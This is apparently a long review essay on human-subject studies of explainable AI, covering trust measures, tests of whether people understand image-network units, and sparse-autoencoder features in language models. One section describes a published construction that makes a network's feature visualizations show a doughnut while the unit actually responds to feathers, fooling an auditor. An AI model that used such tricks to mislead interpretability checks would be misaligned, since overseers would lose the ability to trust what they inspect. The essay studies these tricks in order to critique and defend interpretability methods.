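The person in the third row accepts half of the model's errors and rejects ten correct predictions, yet scores 1, which Miller describes as perfectly calibrated trust. The person in the last row has perfectly calibrated trust but gets the lowest score, which would count as distrust. This happens because T falls when people are more accurate than the model, whatever the reason. A low value can therefore reflect either unwarranted distrust or skill. High values are also ambiguous, since someone who always copies a model that is right 99% of the time would get 1.09.

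Miller's own objection is that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance. Two people can agree because one followed the other or because both recognised the correct answer. To measure reliance, Miller suggests showing participants the case without the explanation or the model's answer, and asking whether they want to decide themselves or leave the decision to the model.

The published coefficients illustrate the objection well:

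| Task | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Film reviews | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

Workers without highlights had no contact with the model, so their scores of 0.946 and 0.713 can't measure trust in it. The scores reflect how similar the workers' mistakes happened to be to the model's. Only a change from this baseline could be an effect of the explanations. On the film reviews, the change was large, and Schmidt and Biessmann conclude from the score of 1.215 that workers with COVAR highlights trusted the model too much. The highlights did pull answers towards the model's predictions, but they also made workers more accurate. The workers didn't know that a model existed, so at most they trusted the three highlighted words.

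Random highlights on the book task gave the lowest coefficient, 0.673, but this value comes from a separate experiment and is probably not comparable with the others. Random highlights reduced the transfer rate for the model's predictions by only 4.5% compared with no highlights. If the baseline was the same as in the main experiment, a coefficient of 0.673 would mean that random highlights raised the transfer rate for the true labels by about a third, more than any real explanation did. The baseline therefore probably differed.

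### Faulty heatmaps and the network's guess

Chu and colleagues used a simpler measure of agreement, the difference in years between a participant's guess and the network's prediction, and counted a smaller difference as more trust. This measure has the same weakness, because a participant who would have guessed 52 anyway counts as completely trusting when the network also outputs 52. Chu and colleagues asked their 75 most accurate participants how they had used the predictions. About 28% had started from the prediction, 22% had adjusted a guess of their own, and 10% had ignored the prediction, though their guesses could still have been close to it.

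Faulty heatmaps did not significantly increase participants' distance from the prediction. Participants who saw random blobs, or heatmaps from the network that relied on background brightness, stayed about as close to the prediction as those who saw no heatmap. This was also true when the prediction was inaccurate. Some participants noticed the problem, and one described the heatmaps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But on average, people rated the background network's heatmaps 5.05 out of 7, only slightly lower than the real ones.

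Borowski and colleagues' statement that faulty explanations "do not decrease trust" is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports, because the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. The 95% intervals include the possibility that random heatmaps moved guesses up to 1.48 years away from the prediction, and that the network's own heatmaps moved them up to 1.08 years closer. Chu and colleagues note that effects of this size would be 30–40% of the average distance between guesses and the prediction without a heatmap.

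Whether trust should have fallen is also debatable. Miller sets out four requirements for testing how an explanation affects trust. Participants need a task with measurable performance, something to lose, and a choice about whether to rely on the machine. The experimenters also need to vary how trustworthy the machine is, because a good explanation should lower trust in a bad model. Chu and colleagues met the first two, since they doubled the pay of the best performers. They varied the quality of the heatmaps, but the predictions always came from the same fairly good network, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a poor heatmap and continuing to use the predictions.

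Still, participants could not know that the heatmap and the prediction came from different sources. To them, a heatmap that highlighted the wall was evidence that the network estimated ages from the wall. The result does not show that anybody trusted a bad model, but I think it is worrying because people who overlook such evidence when it is false would probably also overlook it if the network really did use the wall.

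### Stated trust and actual decisions

The choice of measure matters when stated trust does not closely predict behaviour. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) measured both stated trust and behaviour in 34 people with programming experience. Each participant judged nine real changes to a software project, three with each version of an AI reviewer. One version only recommended accepting or rejecting the change, another added written comments, and the third also explained the comments next to the relevant lines of code.

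| Version | Stated trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With comments and explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants reported the most trust in the most detailed version but agreed most often with the middle one. After correction for multiple comparisons, these two versions did not differ significantly in stated trust (p = .28) or agreement (p = .06), so the reversal is only suggestive. Participants' written reasons offer some support for it, since every response that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from the most detailed version, perhaps because it gave people more to object to. The experiment can't show whether such doubts are useful, because the recommendations always matched the project developers' actual decisions.

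In *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of fact-checking with AI support, people who reported more trust in the system also followed its advice more often. But stated trust was only weakly related to how often they used the AI's explanations (r = .26), accounting for about 7% of the variation in that use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same statistics, to the third decimal place, but calls the trust questionnaire score "subjective reliance".

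Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by recording what people decide before and after they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and kept 22 of 729 search results. In 20 of the 22, people decided in several steps, so the researchers could see whether advice had changed an answer. The interventions in these experiments, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

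The largest synthesis of research on explanations and trust mixes these measures. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results. It is weak on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

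The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of this variation comes from differences between the studies rather than chance, and the reported spread implies true correlations from roughly 0 in some settings to almost 0.4 in others. According to Atf and Lewis, 60 of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They do not separate experiments that added an explanation from surveys that asked people how explainable a system seemed. In such a survey, people who like a system may rate it highly on everything, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect on trust. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that adding an explanation raises trust, and it was not designed to test whether any added trust is warranted.

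### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can follow them but can't easily check the answer. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

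The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Explanations rated helpful |
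|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, yet they accepted more wrong answers with it than in any other condition. The rating question asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments could not have done this, because a different model wrote them afterwards. Participants rated the reasoning trace helpful least often, although it was the only text R1 had produced on the way to its answer, so the ratings clearly did not reflect where the explanations came from. Even a trace, though, isn't necessarily an accurate account of a model's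 computation.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A muddled trace may be a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with showing no explanation. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the fourth column of the table), and this was highest when participants saw only the answer. Their conclusion fits the share of wrong answers that participants accepted (the third column) better. Even by that measure, traces made no difference and one-sided arguments added just under four percentage points. With about 100 wrong answers per group, that means four more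 wrong answers accepted, which could easily be chance.

One-sided arguments also led participants to accept many more right answers, so their judgements were more accurate overall than with no explanation. Participants accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw one-sided arguments, and 46.9% when they also saw the case against the answer. This reduction is uncertain, because its 95% interval would run from about −3 to +25 points if every judgement were independent, and should be wider because each participant judged several answers. The result is a good reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it does not prove that they work.

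### Whether trust follows accuracy

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured calibration more directly and with a larger sample. They showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 skin lesions, each with a network's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. Calibration was the distance between such ratings and measures of the network's real performance, such as its accuracy on the cases a participant had seen. For example, someone whose ratings averaged 70 for a network that was right 60% of the time would be off by 10 points.

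Before the task, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. Another group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a great deal. Only learning about this limitation affected the ratings given during the task, and the effect was inconsistent. Compared with seeing no examples, it significantly changed the calibration of trust for three of six performance measures. It did not reliably change answers to a general trust questionnaire. Calibration also did not improve as participants worked through the 15 cases.

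The set of cases participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, the distance between their trust rating and the accuracy of the predictions in the set. The information they received beforehand added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people notice how good the predictions are, but the 31% overstates how much they noticed. If everyone gave a rating of 70, the distance would still be larger for a set with 50% accuracy than for one with 70%, so the set would explain much of the variation in calibration even if nobody noticed anything. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a fairer measure of what people noticed.

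Participants also hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, as their ratings of the three had correlations of .87 to .93. Even when researchers define these terms carefully, participants may still report one general impression, which is a good reason to record their decisions as well. Everyone in the experiment saw the same kind of heatmap, so the results show how poorly trust followed accuracy with this explanation, but not whether trust would have followed accuracy even less closely without one.

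### When more trust is an improvement

A good explanation should reduce trust in a flawed model, although many researchers treat an increase in trust as a success. Fewer people trusted Ribeiro's wolf classifier, which detected snow instead of wolves, after they saw explanations of it. Atf and Lewis make the same point by citing Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust because they let people find out which is appropriate. Atf and Lewis advise developers to make systems more trustworthy, which developers can control, instead of trying to make users more trusting.

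More trust can nevertheless be useful if the model is usually right. Let q be the share of cases in which the model is right, c the share of its right answers that people accept, and m the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The share of correct judgements is then

q × c + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

The table applies this formula to the acceptance rates from the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The first column of results is for their model, which was right half the time. The second is for a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

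| Condition | Correct judgements, model right 50% of the time | Correct judgements, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53% | 59% |
| Argument for | 58% | 71% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 66% |
| Accepting every answer | 50% | 90% |

Two-sided arguments do best with the weaker model, but with the stronger one, the more persuasive one-sided arguments do better, and accepting everything is better still. The order reverses because persuasion helps when there are few errors to catch. This reason applies generally, though the acceptance rates are too uncertain for the exact figures to matter.

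The ranking changes again if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. If rejecting a right answer counts as one unit of harm, accepting every one of 100 answers from the stronger model causes 100 units. One-sided arguments lead to about 81 units and two-sided arguments to about 76, so two-sided arguments become the better explanation, even though they produce less trust and the model is just as accurate as before.

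## Testing whether people understand units inside image networks

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people understand a single unit in the middle of an image classifier by asking participants to predict which photographs would activate it. Such a unit produces no recommendation, so a study can't measure whether people agree with it, rely on it or catch its mistakes.

### One trial, step by step

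Borowski and colleagues treated each whole feature map in the network GoogLeNet as one unit and averaged its activations over all positions, so every photograph had one number per unit. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by this number.

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle, one from near the top of the activation ranking and one from the very bottom. The participant chose which photograph belonged with the strongly activating images and clicked a number next to it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). There was no time limit. After each answer, the screen showed the correct choice, and the next trial was about a different unit.

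The references were feature visualizations in some blocks of trials and natural exemplars in others. The researchers ran the optimisation in reverse to make synthetic references that activated the unit very weakly. In another condition, participants saw only the two photographs, without references. Lay participants didn't need to know what a unit is. The experimenter told them that a computer program had favourite images and asked them to find another.

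Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to know how helpful such images can be at best. The strongly activating query always ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was always among the bottom 20.

### Photographs did better than synthetic images

Experiment I had ten participants, all of whom knew about convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The researchers picked nine of the units by hand because they looked easy to interpret, and chose the other 36 at random. Experiment II had 23 participants and covered 80 units. It left out the condition without references and varied how many reference images people saw. The table shows the share of correct choices, with a margin of two standard errors.

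| References | Experiment I, nine strong and nine weak | Experiment II, nine strong and nine weak | Experiment II, one strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% ± 4 | 72% ± 4 | 64% ± 5 |
| Natural exemplars | 92% ± 2 | 91% ± 3 | 73% ± 4 |
| None | close to 50% | – | – |

In Experiment I, participants got about 37 of 45 trials right with feature visualizations and about 41 with natural exemplars. When they were right, they were also more confident with exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the exemplars only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

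Participants in Experiment II were again more accurate with exemplars than with feature visualizations, but the gap was larger. With the same arrangement of images, it grew from 10 points to 19, because accuracy with feature visualizations fell from 82% to 72% while accuracy with exemplars stayed about the same. The two experiments used different units, and more than half of the participants in Experiment II were lay people, but the data don't show what caused the fall. For this arrangement, the paper's abstract reports only the higher figure, 82%.

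Extra reference images tended to help, especially when they were photographs. Some participants explained that they used the weakly activating images to work by elimination. If one query clearly belonged with those images, the other had to be the answer. A participant can therefore score well on a unit by recognising what it does not respond to.

### Experts, hand-picked units and gut feelings

Lay participants in Experiment II did about as well as experts (p = .44). This is encouraging for later studies, which can recruit online workers. However, with 13 lay people and 10 experts, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

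Units that the researchers had picked by hand were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two kinds of reference (p = .035). Picking units by hand therefore seems to introduce only a small bias on this task, although critics had suspected that the attractive examples in publications misrepresent the rest of the network.

Participants also used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively the feature visualizations of three units explained photographs that activate those units. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. After Experiment II, they had risen significantly for only one unit. In interviews, some participants called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful study.

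People may be able to predict how a unit will respond without being able to say what it detects. For one unit in an early layer, the reference images seemed to contrast horizontal with vertical stripes. The stripes were clear in the photographs but hard to make out in the synthetic images, yet seven out of ten participants chose correctly with the synthetic images, compared with eight out of ten with photographs. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

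### An advantage for photographs?

The queries were also photographs, so one could object that photographs had an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want to know how a network handles them. They add that supporters of feature visualization consider its independence from natural images a strength, since this supposedly lets it show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the extra precision should have helped participants predict the unit's response to photographs, but it did not.

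The reply is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't explain why participants did better with photographs. Suppose that a unit responds to fur and that all nine strong references show dogs. A participant who sees a dog and a bus in the middle will correctly pick the dog without having worked out whether the unit responds to fur, ears or the lawn behind the dog. Matching whole scenes is much easier between two photographs than between a photograph and a synthetic image. To find out whether people know which part of the scene matters, an experimenter has to change one part and keep the rest the same.

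### Naming a unit and predicting it

As far as the earlier studies show, Borowski and colleagues were the first to ask people to predict how hidden units respond, but people had already judged the internal parts of models in other ways.

The oldest precedent comes from topic models, statistical models that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced a test for these models called word intrusion. A participant sees six words, five of which are highly probable in one topic, and has to find the sixth, the intruder. The intruder is easy to find among "violin", "cello", "flute", "trumpet", "drum" and "glacier". If participants can't recognise anything the five topic words have in common, they can only guess. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* later used the same idea with groups of image segments.

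| Test | What people saw | What they did | What decided whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion (2009) | six words | found the word that did not belong | the topic model |
| Zhou and colleagues (2014) | image segments that most activate a unit | named what they shared, marked those that did not fit | nothing outside their own judgement |
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | image patches and a label | accepted or rejected the label | nothing outside their own judgement |
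| Borowski and colleagues | reference images and two new photographs | chose the one that activates the unit | the network's activations |

Scoring people on a model's internal parts was not new in 2020, because the correct answer in Chang's test already came from inside a model. That test measures whether the parts of a topic make sense together, not whether people can use what they have seen to judge a new case.

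The earlier work on hidden units had no such answer to check against, so a name could fit the images that activated a unit most strongly and fail on others, as with the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined. A prediction test can show that such a name is wrong, but only if the new images include cases where it fails. Borowski's queries came from the two extremes of the ranking, where the name "butterfly" would probably have worked.

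### Which part of the picture matters?

In 2021, much of the same team tested whether people know which part of a scene activates a unit. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more.

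Matching whole scenes does not help here, because both copies show the same scene. Feature visualizations should have an advantage, since their supporters say they isolate the cause of an activation.

Five groups of 50 Mechanical Turk workers took part. Each group saw either nine reference images of one kind per trial or none. One group saw five photographs and four synthetic images. Another saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that affected the unit most. The paper's two first authors also did the task, to estimate the best performance to expect from a person.

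| References | Workers | First authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |

People scored significantly higher, by six or seven points, with any kind of reference than with none. The four kinds of reference did not differ significantly from one another. Feature visualizations therefore had no detectable advantage over the other references on the kind of question they are supposed to help with most, although a small advantage is possible given the margins of three to four points.

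Even the gain over having no references is modest compared with the results of simple rules. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Workers with references beat these rules by at most four points, although neither rule uses any information about the unit.

The task itself may be part of the problem. The two squares sometimes had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. The squares were also all the same size, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. People scored clearly below 50% on one unit, while a few units were easy. The first authors' scores suggest there was little room to do much better than the workers.

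Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the older task with online workers, and photographs again outperformed synthetic images. Photographs therefore had an advantage when the two queries showed different scenes, but did about as well as synthetic images when both showed the same one. This suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from matching scenes, but does not prove it, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

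### Nine networks and no gain from size

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and by 2023 image classifiers had become much larger and more accurate. There was reason to hope that their units had also become easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks also have more units, so they might not need to pack several features into each one.

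Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with Borowski's task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters (the values adjusted during training) to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers passed the attention checks and did 40 trials each. About 30 people judged each of the 767 units under each condition.

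With natural exemplars, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. They did no better on any other network than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the newest designs. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that newer networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy has weaker support than the finding that larger networks were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so they could have missed improvements of two or three points.

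Exemplars, which were photographs, helped participants more than synthetic feature visualizations in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left out feature visualizations for the other two networks, both vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them. Feature visualizations helped more for a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input than for an ordinary network of the same design, but even for the more resistant network, exemplars helped far more.

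Units of the same network also differed widely in how easy they were to predict, which the averages don't show. This was only weakly related to a unit's position, except in the two networks with the most training images, where units in later layers were easier to predict. The experiment rests on the assumption that one unit stands for one feature. If a network spreads a feature over many units, people may fail to predict any of them even if they would understand the feature itself. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that people predicted single units better than chance, so looking at them is not hopeless.

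### Less extreme photographs

The strongly activating queries in this experiment came from roughly the top 200 of more than a million photographs (0.02%), so the 80% accuracy may overstate how much people understood of what these units do. For two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on more data, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. They left the references unchanged.

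Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply at the first step, although a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. It fell further at the harder levels. With feature visualizations, which the researchers tested on only one of the two networks, accuracy fell almost to chance.

An easy trial can't distinguish a correct idea of a unit from a vague one. Suppose a unit responds to the texture of dog fur. The photographs that activate it most are close-ups of dogs, and those that activate it least might show office buildings. One participant thinks the unit detects fur, another thinks animals, and a third thinks brown things. All three correctly choose the dog over the building. At the 99th percentile, the photograph may show a woollen blanket or a lizard, and only the first participant still has a good chance of being right. The drop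 in accuracy suggests that many correct answers at the extremes came from ideas that were only roughly right.

Explanations also need to cover the middle of the range, because on an ordinary photograph most units are far below their maximum and the network adds up many moderate activations to reach its decision. A person who can only tell a unit's highest activations from its lowest could not say what the unit contributed to that decision. Borowski and colleagues had warned that their results might not hold for less extreme queries, and had proposed testing such queries.

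Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. A unit might respond most strongly to one kind of thing and less strongly to another, in which case participants could not have learned about the second kind from the references. For a sample of GoogLeNet units, the researchers found that activations formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the high end, and concluded that the references and the harder queries belonged together. This only partly answers the concern, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also produce a single hump. If the references did leave something out, that would be another reason not to treat a high score on extreme images as understanding of the whole unit.

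Units that people predicted well at the extremes were not reliably easy at the harder levels, so the easy test can't identify the units that people really understand. The comparison of all nine networks shows that size did not make the extremes easier to tell apart, but it has the same limitation because seven of them never had the harder test.

### The IMI dataset and the price of a full test

Zimmermann and colleagues released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). It contains more than 130,000 responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence rating and response time, along with the images that participants saw. About 76,000 passed all the quality checks, and the researchers recommend these for analysis.

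They estimate that testing every one of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is less than $4 per unit, far below the $600 that Oikarinen and colleagues estimated for checking one explanation against a whole image dataset. It is cheaper because the 30 answers per unit cover only extreme photographs and leave most of the dataset unchecked. The price would rise quickly with larger networks, several kinds of explanation and harder queries.

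The dataset is meant to help researchers build automated measures that agree with people's scores. Two simple measures did not work, because units were not consistently easier to predict when their activation was concentrated in one part of the image or when they were active on few images.

### When a visualization misleads

In all of these experiments, accuracy could be low because participants missed something that the images show. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied the images instead, asking whether a feature visualization of a unit has to reflect how the unit responds to photographs at all. Their main experiments had no human participants.

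They began by building a network that deceives its viewers. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected the three to a new unit A:

B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

Here k is a very large number, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. The researchers used a variant of this circuit to make units' feature visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

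Such a circuit matters to an auditor inspecting a network that somebody else built, though nobody expects one to occur by accident. It also raises the question of whether ordinary networks treat synthetic images differently from photographs. Borowski and colleagues had already noticed that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified GoogLeNet. For each class, they made a feature visualization of the output unit and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations caused by a synthetic cat were no more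 like those caused by a photograph of a cat than those caused by a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is too strong as a general claim, because participants who saw only synthetic images predicted responses to photographs well above chance. The check also covered output units, while Borowski's participants judged hidden ones. A more cautious reading is that the synthetic images contain some information about a unit's response to photographs, mixed with patterns that photographs never produce, and that viewers can't tell the two apart.

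Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a unit's extremes. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, with maximum f_max and minimum f_min. A person who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's activations run from 0 to 10, for example, always guessing 5 gives an error of at most 5. According to the theorem, seeing the images that produce the unit's maximum and minimum activations can't guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any way of interpreting those images, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the viewer's prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. The viewer can't even be certain whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

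The theorem describes the worst case. Real units may behave far more regularly, and participants usually saw nine images of each kind instead of one. But the theorem does fit the harder version of the task, in which participants know the ends of the range and have to guess about the middle. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to come up with ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always showing real images next to the visualizations. They add that people can manipulate natural exemplars too.

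### Newer visualizations and a missing comparison

The experiments up to 2023 used one family of synthetic images, so a better way of generating them might change the result. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs, and optimises only how the waves line up. This prevents the fine-grained noise that spoils visualizations of large networks.

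*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moved further from the original idea by no longer searching for the image with the highest activation. The method collects real image patches that activate a unit, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches. It also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not end up in the picture of a beak.

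Görgün and colleagues had 58 people judge images produced by VITAL and rival methods. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image matched a class name, and how well an image for a hidden unit matched real patches that activate it. They also described images of classes in their own words. VITAL did better than its rivals on all three tasks. But the ratings for hidden units measured resemblance to the real patches, which VITAL optimises. A high rating therefore shows that the method achieved its aim, not that people can predict how the unit will behave.

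A smaller experiment with 42 people came closer to testing prediction. The supplement to *VITAL* describes it as a choice task that follows the protocol of the 2021 occlusion study. On nine hidden units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older method. These percentages match 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, which would put VITAL eight answers ahead of MACO. If the answers were independent, a lead this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Because the experiment covered only nine units, it is even less certain that the result holds for the rest of the network.

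The supplement reports no condition with natural exemplars, although Borowski and colleagues had proposed them as the baseline that new visualizations should beat. The omission matters especially for VITAL because the method starts from a set of real patches. Anyone who can make a VITAL image of a unit could show people those patches instead, and the experiment does not show which would help them more.

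## Human studies of language-model neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Borowski's and Zimmermann's experiments treated each unit as the thing to be understood, but by 2023 researchers who study language models had begun to doubt this approach. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the AI company Anthropic's own summary of that work, mentions a neuron in a small language model that is active in academic citations and in many unrelated contexts. Someone who reads the texts that activate such a neuron may find no common theme.

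### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to recover these directions.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a model has two neurons but represents three topics: sports as the direction (0.8, 0.6), oil as (0.8, −0.6) and elections as (−1, 0). The SAE measures how well a word's activations match a direction by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results.

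| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Match with sports | Match with oil | Match with elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goals" | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1.4 | −4 |
| "barrel" | 4 | −3 | 1.4 | 5 | −4 |

Neuron 1 has the same activation for both words, so it looks like a neuron for sports and oil. If the SAE can keep only the best-matching feature, "goals" activates the sports feature alone, with a value of 5. Multiplying the sports direction by 5 gives (4, 3), the original activations.

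In general, for a list of activations x,

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z contains the feature activations, TopK sets all but the k largest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the toy example, k is 1, b is zero and the rows of W_enc are the three directions. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Training uses no list of topics, so each learned feature is identified only by a number.

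In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science/technology. At the layer they chose, the model represents each token (a word or part of one) as 768 numbers. The SAE has 6,144 features, and at most eight can be active for any token. One feature activates on sports statistics.

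Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations from a few active features without any of those features matching a human concept. People therefore still have to inspect the features to see whether they are understandable.

### Rating, naming and predicting a feature

A judge usually sees the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly, with the responsible words or image patches marked. The judge can then rate whether the feature has a clear meaning, name it, or predict how it will respond to a new text or image.

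These tasks can give different results for the same feature. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature automatically labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". Most of its top texts fit the label, but one uses "plant" to mean a factory. A rater would probably call this feature interpretable, and many people would name it "plants". Only predicting the feature's response to a sentence like "the plant makes engines" would show that the name is wrong.

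The earliest of these studies used human ratings. Before SAEs were common, Anthropic's researchers tried to make neurons easier to understand by changing the function that computes their activations. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that this substantially increased the share of neurons that seemed to match an understandable concept "on quick investigation". The experiments were randomised and blinded. Blinding matters here because people can find a theme in almost any set of texts, and researchers who know which units come from their own method have a reason to look harder for one.

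Later SAE papers established a simpler protocol, in which a judge decides whether a feature is interpretable and answers "yes", "maybe" or "no". Other early papers used language models instead of people as judges.

### Six studies from 2025 and 2026

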